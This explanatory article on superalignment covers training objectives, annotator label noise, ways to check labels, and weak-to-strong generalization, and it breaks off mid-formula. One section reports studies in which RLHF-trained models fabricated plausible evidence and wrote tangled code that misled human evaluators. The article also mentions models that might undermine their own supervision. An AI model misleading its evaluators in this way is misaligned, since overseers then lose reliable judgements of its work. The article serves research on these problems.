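# Superalignment: training models that are stronger than the people who label their data

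## What superalignment means and how a language model is trained

Superalignment is the problem of training an AI model to behave as intended on tasks where the model is better than the people who supply its training labels. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human judgement in the later stages of training. People write sample answers for the model to copy, or they compare two answers and mark the better one. Both methods depend on those people being able to recognise a good answer, which they can no longer do on some tasks.

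Suppose a company pays a programmer to compare a model's answers. The programmer is an annotator, the field's term for a person, or sometimes a model, that supplies demonstrations, ratings or comparisons for training. The model has written two programs in response to a request for a payment system, each several hundred thousand lines long. Both run, but one has a flaw that exposes customers' card numbers under a rare combination of inputs. The programmer has an afternoon, reads a few thousand lines of each, and picks the program with the tidier comments, which is the one with the flaw. That program is then recorded as the better one and used in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives a similar example in which a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether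 such code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

How much harm the wrong choice does depends on how it enters the arithmetic of training.

### Three stages and their objectives

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers written collectively as θ in the formulas below. Training adjusts θ to minimise a quantity called the loss. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and alignment from human preferences.

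In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x$ is a stretch of text $T$ tokens long, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token, $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training text. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

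No annotator takes part in pretraining, and the resulting model simply continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then runs on into senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. The model also learns the mistakes in its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half the public holds a misconception, a good model should be able to recognize it without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

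Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this machine into something that answers questions. Annotators supply demonstrations, each a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and the model learns to reproduce the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

This is the pretraining loss, except that only the tokens of the answer count, so the model learns to write replies and not to guess what users will ask. Lambert puts the number of examples at roughly 10,000 for the canonical early recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and at about a million, most of them written by other models, for Tülu 3, a 2024 open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

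The SFT loss treats every token of $y$ as correct, whatever the quality of the demonstration. If three in ten demonstrations for one kind of request contain the same security bug, the model with the lowest loss will reproduce the bug in three answers out of ten. The loss also includes no examples of what to avoid, which is the reason Huang and colleagues give for adding a further stage.

That further stage is preference training, and many authors reserve the word "alignment" for it. Annotators now look at two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. In the standard procedure, developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with its own parameters φ that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from choices to numbers they need a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

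$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. When the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss. A gap of one point makes the better answer win 73% of the time, and a gap of three points 95%. Developers choose φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

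$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

They then train the language model itself, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim P_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model now gives. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $P_\theta(y\mid x)/P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving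 away, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model tends to give only a few high-scoring answers.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the exact solution of this problem, which is

$$P^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

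with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model would write either of the two payment programs with equal probability, and the reward model scores the leaky one a single point higher. At β = 1 the trained model writes the leaky program 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%. A small β turns a slight error in the reward into nearly certain bad behaviour. A large β protects against that, but only by holding the model to whatever it did before, and it blocks good corrections along with bad ones.

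Reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solve the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends on nothing except the model's own probabilities and those of the reference model, so one can put these straight into the loss for the reward model. The result is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

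$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference model. The steps are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. DPO uses no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. It depends on the annotator in the same way as before, because it aims at the same optimum and is trained on the same choices.

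Current practice is more complicated than three stages. Lambert describes an additional form of reinforcement learning, with "verifiable rewards", in which a program issues the reward, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The use of reinforcement learning of this kind grew quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model, and reinforcement learning's share of computation has risen since. By 2026 several labs were training separate specialists for different skills and merging them into one model; Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, combines nine. For questions about labels, though, the number of stages matters less than the form of the judgement. A point-wise label is a judgement on one answer, and a pair-wise label is a judgement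 on which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

| Training data | What the annotator contributes | Kind of label | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Nothing | None | Next-token loss |
| A prompt and a demonstrated answer | The answer itself | Point-wise | SFT loss |
| A prompt, one answer, and a score or pass/fail mark | A verdict on that answer | Point-wise | Reward in reinforcement learning, or a filter on SFT data |
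| A prompt and two answers | A choice between them | Pair-wise | Reward model, or DPO directly |

### The definition and the two assumptions that fail

Huang and colleagues define superalignment as the machine learning problem of designing effective and efficient algorithms that learn scalably from noisy labels, either point-wise or pair-wise. In their definition, the task has become too complex for human experts to annotate, and the model is stronger than those experts.

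The definition is based on what ordinary training assumes about its data. The SFT loss treats each token of a demonstration as a perfect target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, they argue, implicitly assumes that preference data is flawless and that a flawless reward can be learned from it. Both assumptions fail on hard enough tasks, because experts cannot write reliable answers, and they cannot reliably find the faults in a stronger model's answer or tell which of two answers is better.

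Ordinary training tolerates some wrong labels, and people who run annotation projects expect them. *REALM* (2026), a paper on learning from annotators of uneven quality, notes that the people who produce fine-tuning data differ in expertise, familiarity with the task and attention, and that most developers take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which answer. Lambert observes that a model can recover from some noise in its demonstrations when more training follows. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for error, since it gives annotators a fairly high chance of choosing the worse answer when the two are close in quality and a low chance when they are far apart.

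The ordinary remedies for imperfect labels work when the errors are scattered, fall mostly on near-ties, or can be corrected by a better annotator. On a hard task like judging the payment programs, none of these conditions holds. The sound program is far better than the leaky one, yet the annotator cannot tell which is which. If annotators choose at random between such programs, the Bradley–Terry fit will assign them equal rewards, as if leaking card numbers did not matter. If annotators favour tidy comments, the fit will reward tidy comments. A majority vote among ten programmers with the same habit only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Burns and colleagues make the related point that errors caused by a supervisor's lack of ability depend on the content of the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than random errors.

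### Producing an answer, recognizing one, or neither

On some tasks, such as summarizing a two-page letter, a competent annotator can write a good answer. Demonstrations and comparisons are sound on these tasks, and the methods above work about as intended.

On other tasks, people cannot write a good answer but can recognize one. Few annotators can compose a good sonnet, but many more can pick the better of two. Nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number by hand, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a large part of the case for preference training. A model can therefore surpass all of its annotators without causing a problem for the method, as long as their rankings of its outputs remain reliable.

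Superalignment is hardest when people can neither produce a good answer nor recognize one. Demonstrations are then wrong or missing, comparisons depend on what the annotator is able to see, and there is no trusted answer to check either against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds such tasks throughout safety research itself, for example in judging from a body of correlated evidence whether a new model is safe. Errors in this work could survive extensive human checks. The same paper points out that researchers can so far test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, because those are the only models for which they can judge whether the method succeeded. Burns and colleagues addressed this problem by using a small model in place of the human annotator and training a larger model on its labels.

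A single answer can involve more than one of these cases. A machine can check whether the payment program compiles, and anyone can see whether its screens look right, but the annotator cannot tell whether it leaks. An overall verdict combines all three and will tend to depend on the parts that are easy to see.

"Stronger than the annotators" describes a model's performance on a particular task relative to particular annotators, not the model as a whole. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, a survey by Kim, Yi and colleagues (2024), defines narrow AI as performing at or below human level on its one task, $A(T) \le H(T)$, but gives as examples chess and Go programs, which beat every human player. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reverses the inequality, so that narrow AI is at least as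 good as people on one task and worse on every other. Both papers define superintelligence as far better than people on every task. A model that is far better than experts on some tasks but worse than an ordinary clerk on others is neither narrow AI nor superintelligence under these definitions, yet its annotators may still be unable to judge its work on the tasks where it is ahead.

The 2025 paper's recurring example of a task beyond human supervision is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. A system could do better than its annotators at that task without surpassing people at everything. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can recognize a correct proof they could never have produced. No comparable procedure exists for checking that a program does what the customer would want and nothing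 else, since nobody has written down in full what the customer would want.

### Broader and more formal uses of the word

The term "superalignment" comes from OpenAI, which used it to cover much more than learning from bad labels. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI planned to help human evaluators and to study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, inspect models' internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its safety methods would catch them. Its near-term aim was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then do much of the remaining work.

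OpenAI founded a Superalignment team for this purpose in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had grown to about 25 people. OpenAI moved the work into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share.

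OpenAI's usage covers dangers that Huang and colleagues leave out of their definition. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement mentions that models might learn to detect and undermine their own supervision, whereas a definition in terms of noisy labels treats the model as a passive learner and the annotator's limits as the only source of error. Huang and colleagues do list evaluation among the open research problems, and they propose a training design in which an attacker model searches for the learner's weaknesses and a critic model supplies feedback. Their definition also has an advantage over "much smarter than humans", because an engineer can use it to tell whether a given dataset is affected. It also covers systems that are ahead of people in only one field.

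The 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues attempts something more exact than either. Let $A$ be a model and $H$ a human, and let $U$ be the true usefulness of what each does, averaged over tasks, counting both competence and conformity to values. Ordinary alignment means bringing the two close together: $|U(A) - U(H)| < \epsilon$ for some small ε. For a superhuman model this would be the wrong target, since it would drag the model down to human level. So the paper brings in another quantity, capacity $C(A)$, meaning the knowledge and skills a model has absorbed, mainly in pretraining, as opposed to what it actually does with them. For a model whose capacity far exceeds that of any human, superalignment is then the search for

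$$A^* = \arg\min_A \Big|\, D_U[U(A),U(H)] - D_C[C(A),C(H)] \,\Big|$$

with $C(A)$ held fixed. $D_U$ compares model and human in what they do, and $D_C$ compares them in what they know. The model's lead in behaviour should match its lead in knowledge. A model that recognizes harmful text without difficulty and writes it anyway is a familiar example of the gap that is left to close.

Unlike the other two definitions, this one allows that the ability may already be inside the model, so that training only has to draw it out. It also names values explicitly, while the definition by Huang and colleagues mentions only labels. But the formula is hard to use, because the definition calls $D_U$ and $D_C$ "comparable measures" without specifying them, and knowledge and usefulness have no common unit. Unless $D_U$ is signed, a model that did far worse than people could satisfy the equation as well as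 one that did far better. Combining competence and conformity into a single $U$ also hides the outcome that safety researchers worry about most, in which a model becomes more able and less obedient while $U$ stays the same. The paper has to split $U$ into its two parts again to describe that danger.

$U$ is also unavailable on exactly the tasks in question, as the paper acknowledges when it proposes to approximate it. The definition by Huang and colleagues requires only showing that the labels on a given task are unreliable, which can be measured wherever the truth about some of the answers eventually becomes known.

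## How to tell that a task has outrun its annotators

A developer can estimate how unreliable the labels are before training anything on them. For comparisons, the number to estimate is the flip rate ε, the share of pair-wise labels that name the worse answer as the better one. An average like this hides a good deal, because some pairs mislead annotators far more than others. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, a paper on preference training with noisy labels, therefore give each pair its own flip probability. If $z$ is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, then

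$$\eta(z) = P(\text{the annotator picks the worse answer} \mid z), \qquad \varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_z[\eta(z)]$$

Label error is random when $\eta(z) = \varepsilon$ for every pair, and systematic when $\eta(z)$ depends on what the answers contain. The same definitions apply when annotators mark a single answer good or bad, with a wrong mark in place of a flip.

The Bradley–Terry model already includes a mild systematic error, because it expects annotators to make more mistakes on near-ties. Zhu and colleagues write the probability that an annotator picks the worse answer as $\eta(z) = 1 - \sigma\big(\alpha(r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l))\big)$, where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse answers, $r^*$ is an answer's true quality, and α sets how well annotators can tell the two apart. This formula keeps η below one half, so it assumes that most annotators are right about any given pair. That assumption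 may not hold on a hard task. If nine programmers in ten would choose the leaky payment program for its tidy comments, η for that pair is 0.9, however serious the leak is.

### Why voting and agreement mislead

Suppose each annotator is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3$, or 21.6%. With nine annotators, the majority is wrong about 9.9% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as more are added. But if 60% of annotators get an item wrong, a majority vote of nine is wrong about 73% of the time, and adding annotators pushes the error rate towards 100%.

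Two datasets can have the same flip rate and respond to voting in opposite ways:

| | Every item misleads 30% of annotators | Half the items mislead nobody, half mislead 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is wrong | 30% | 30% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| A majority of nine is wrong | 9.9% | 36.7% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 76% |

The dataset on the right has higher agreement but less accurate majority labels. Two independent annotators who each err with probability η give the same label with probability $(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$, which is the same for η and 1 − η. An item that 90% of people get right and an item that 90% get wrong both produce 82% agreement. Votes on an item can therefore show how much people agree, but not whether the majority is correct.

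Voting helps on tasks people can do. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), 747 workers sorted small photographs into ten classes such as ships, deer and cats. Single labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and combining three per image reduced the error to 9.03%. If the workers' errors had been independent, the combined error would have been at most about 8%, so they shared some mistakes but not many.

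### Five checks to run before training

The only way to check labels against the truth is to mix in items whose correct answers the developer already knows. On hard tasks, developers usually get such items by planting errors. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) starts from correct reference solutions and injects faults that should each lower the score by a set number of points. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and took around fifty minutes per example, yet language models caught substantially more of the bugs.

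Planted errors tend to differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found their inserted bugs more severe and harder to spot than the bugs contractors had reported in ordinary work. But a person had already caught each of those reported bugs, so that sample is skewed towards easy bugs. Neither sample gives the error rate on faults that nobody has noticed. With 100 known-answer items and a measured error rate of 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to judge a task but not to rank the people who work on it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) derives a lower bound on the combined risk of passing a careless annotator and failing a careful one, and this bound rises as the two kinds of annotator become more alike.

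A cheaper check is to have items labelled again, by the same person or by someone else. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked. Three days later, ten of them compared 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side in 68.0% of pairs, 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. If each choice has the same independent chance of being flipped, 68% consistency corresponds to a 20% chance, or somewhat less if some of the second choices were ties. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator's labels for a set of images served as the standard for everyone else's. On relabelling after about three months, that annotator changed 54% of exact labels. Most of the changes were between neighbouring classes, and 89% of the images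 that received a visibility class both times kept the same rating when the classes were grouped into good and poor.

Relabelling measures only the random part of the error. A person who misjudges a program the same way every time will look perfectly reliable, and a second person with the same training may well make the same mistake.

A developer can find out whether more time would help by comparing hurried annotators with unhurried ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, with a model arguing for one of them. The readers were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Small groups of people with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so the task was within human ability and the readers mostly lacked time. The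 code reviewers at OpenAI had fifty minutes and still missed bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Longer deadlines would not fix the last two problems.

For the same reason, rushing people is an imperfect way to imitate a task that is beyond them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) gave workers 30 to 60 seconds per comparison on everyday instructions. The training results most resembled those from the paper's simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still tell good answers from bad. The paper warns that errors made under time pressure may not match errors caused by a lack of ability.

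Another way is to compare the labels that experts and non-experts give the same items. Jha (2026) did this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The filter favours easy items, so Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound. Across the whole set, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

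Jha also found that the two groups diverged about as much on clear calls as on close ones, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts more divergence on close calls. Divergence was 48% for pairs from closely matched models and 51% for pairs from models far apart in quality. This test is indirect, because a good model can still write a bad answer. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order because the differences cancelled in the averages. A stable leaderboard is thus no evidence that the individual labels used in preference training are sound.

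When the groups disagree, the experts are probably right more often, but the comparison cannot prove this, and it misses anything the experts overlook.

The remaining check is to plot error on the known-answer items against difficulty. *EduPanel* (2026) provides three points on such a curve. Experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Detecting errors did little to improve the labels, since the experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A developer should therefore plot errors in the labels people finally record, rather than the number of faults they say they noticed.

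Difficulty has to be measured by something other than the labels, such as the size of the planted error or the length of the program. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians grading AI health answers disagreed most on answers of middling quality. But the measure of quality came from the same physicians' grades, and the paper notes that part of the pattern follows mathematically from this. Plotting agreement instead of error is even riskier. As the error rate η rises from 0 to 1, agreement falls to a half at η = 0.5 and then recovers, so the hardest items can look as clean as the easiest. A two-way label carries no information at 50% error, and above that it trains the model toward the wrong answer. If neither more time nor more expertise brings the error back down, the task has outrun its annotators. However, error can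 only be plotted up to the hardest item whose answer somebody knows.

### Where the published error rates come from

The usual estimate that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Its table of earlier measurements has only one entry for human annotators, 19 to 37%, from a set of chatbot comparisons called MT-Bench. The other entries are for AI raters (15% to over 41%) and reward models (21 to 37%). In this table, a label is wrong, or "noisy", if it differs from a reference label, such as an expert's.

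The human entry is therefore closer to a rate of disagreement than to a rate of error. Borgohain and Mariathas, citing the same 2023 study of MT-Bench, put agreement between humans at just over 80%, which appears to be the complement of the 19% disagreement rate. If two people disagree on 19% of two-way choices and their errors are random, each is wrong only about 11% of the time. If they share mistakes, the true error rate could be higher by an unknown amount. Ties also inflate the disagreement rate. When Jha compared labels from the MT-Bench team with those from recruited experts, the labels differed on 30.5% of items but the winner reversed on only 8.5%. So 20 to 40% is a fair description of how often preference labels fail to match some other label, but there is little evidence for it as an estimate of ε on tasks beyond the annotators' ability.

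McAleese and colleagues came closer to counting real errors in production data. They ran a critic, a model that looks for faults, on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, so it is not the error rate of the dataset, and the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the critic helped people find serious faults that ordinary review had missed, even though it was trained on code and most of the tasks were not code.

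Recent studies of expert work mostly measure how often the experts agree. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 186 physicians judged whether answers met set criteria, and they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI proofs of research-level problems from 0 to 3, and two graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. In some cases, the second grader wrongly failed a proof because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. Such errors would be more common with a stronger model that draws on a wider literature.

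Asking annotators to flag their doubts may not help much. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs, could mark a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. The flags alone do not show whether those proofs were easy to grade or the judges did not know when they were out of their depth.

### Differing values or mistakes?

Two annotators who choose different answers may want different things, in which case neither label is an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and as signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of open-ended requests, mostly from real users. Many such requests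 have more than one good answer. A flip rate ε assumes that one answer is better, so ε is undefined where the better answer depends on who is asking.

A good deal of disagreement among experts is plainly error. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that graduate and undergraduate graders often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake in the proof. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. The identity of the physician accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in grades, so consistently strict or lenient graders explain little of it. But most of the variation was specific to individual cases and remains unexplained, and some of it could still be a matter of judgement.

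Developers can partly separate disagreements caused by mistakes from those caused by different preferences. They can split the overall verdict into questions of fact, such as whether a payment program exposes card numbers, and questions of preference, such as whether readable code is worth a slower checkout. On the factual questions, each annotator gives a reason, and the developer shows both annotators whichever reason can be checked. An annotator who overlooked the leak will normally change the label once a test run exposes it, but one who prefers readable code has no reason to change theirs.

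Repeating a question can help show whether an annotator has a genuine preference, which should stay the same in a second session, under an equivalent wording, and with the answers in a different order. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded preferences are answers produced on demand by annotators with no settled view, rather than values or factual mistakes. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of this kind, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also describe a problem that repeat tests don't detect, in which an annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" while a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive", so the two are answering different questions. Detecting this requires several items on the same criterion, or asking annotators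 what they took the word to mean.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A flip rate measured before training describes the answers the model gives at that point. Training on human approval rewards whatever people approve, including errors they miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as one reason to expect flaws in AI-written research to get past reviewers.

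Wen and colleagues tested this by training small language models (about 7 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning and having people judge answers from before and after training. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained to imitate human judgements of answers paired with supporting arguments, and the other trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

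| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more varied tests, so they had not become lazier. The trained models fabricated more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less.

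In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the training setup cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models were never given the story. Under those conditions, a model could only learn to make its answers sound right. With full stories and a newer model, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. In the programming task, the setup truncated about a third of the problems and capped answer length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

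Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of what people accepted still stand. The claim that ordinary training produces an effect this large has lost most of its support. The broken setup resembles superalignment in that the reward came from a judge who could not check the answer, but it differs in that a model stronger than its annotators can often find the truth. In the repaired experiment, learning the truth earned more reward than bluffing. It is still unclear how often that holds when the task really is beyond the judge's ability.

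Known-answer items go out of date as the model trains. A developer who checked the student programmers before training would have measured a false positive rate of 30%, but their rate on the trained model's programs was 48%. Developers therefore need to make new items from the trained model's answers after each substantial round of training.

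## How to test a training method with a weaker model as annotator

A developer who finds that the labels are unreliable still has to choose a way of training on them, and needs a test that separates good methods from bad ones. The test has to use correct answers rather than more labels from the same people. If programmers preferred leaky payment programs with tidy comments in the training data, they will prefer them in the test data too, and a model that has learned to copy their mistakes will get a perfect score. The correct answers have to be kept out of training, because a method that depends on them can't be used on tasks where nobody has them.

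Burns and colleagues met both conditions by choosing tasks with known answers and using a small language model, which often answers incorrectly, as the annotator. The small model stands in for people, and the larger model trained on its labels stands in for a future model that is better than people at the task.

### The procedure and its score

The experiment has four steps for each task:

1. Split the dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
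2. Have the weak supervisor label the second half. It has never seen these examples, so its labels contain the mistakes it makes on new material.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This model is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

All three models then answer the same test questions, and their accuracies give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

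$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and anything above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization. A PGR of 1 means that training on the supervisor's labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers would score 0, even though it fit its training labels perfectly.

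Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which risked tuning the methods to the test. To guard against this, they developed the methods without using GPT-4 (their largest model) or about half of the language tasks.

### When the score misleads

PGR is a ratio of two differences, and it becomes unstable when the lower one is small. With 2,000 test questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the student's measured accuracy is one point too high and the gap is 20 points, PGR is off by 0.05. If the gap is two points, it is off by 0.5. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applied the same kind of ratio to models trained to make systematic errors, warns that it can grow arbitrarily large when floor and ceiling nearly coincide. The paper's remedy is to average the performances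 first and take the ratio afterwards. Two invented tasks show the difference:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60% | 72% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Task B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Mean of the two PGRs | | | | 1.8 |
| PGR of the mean accuracies | 69.5% | 77% | 80% | 0.71 |

Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across their language tasks, which also keeps one freak value from dominating.

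Mistakes in the answers used for marking do less damage than one might expect, as long as they are random. If a share ε of the test answers is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ on a two-way task will appear to have accuracy

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

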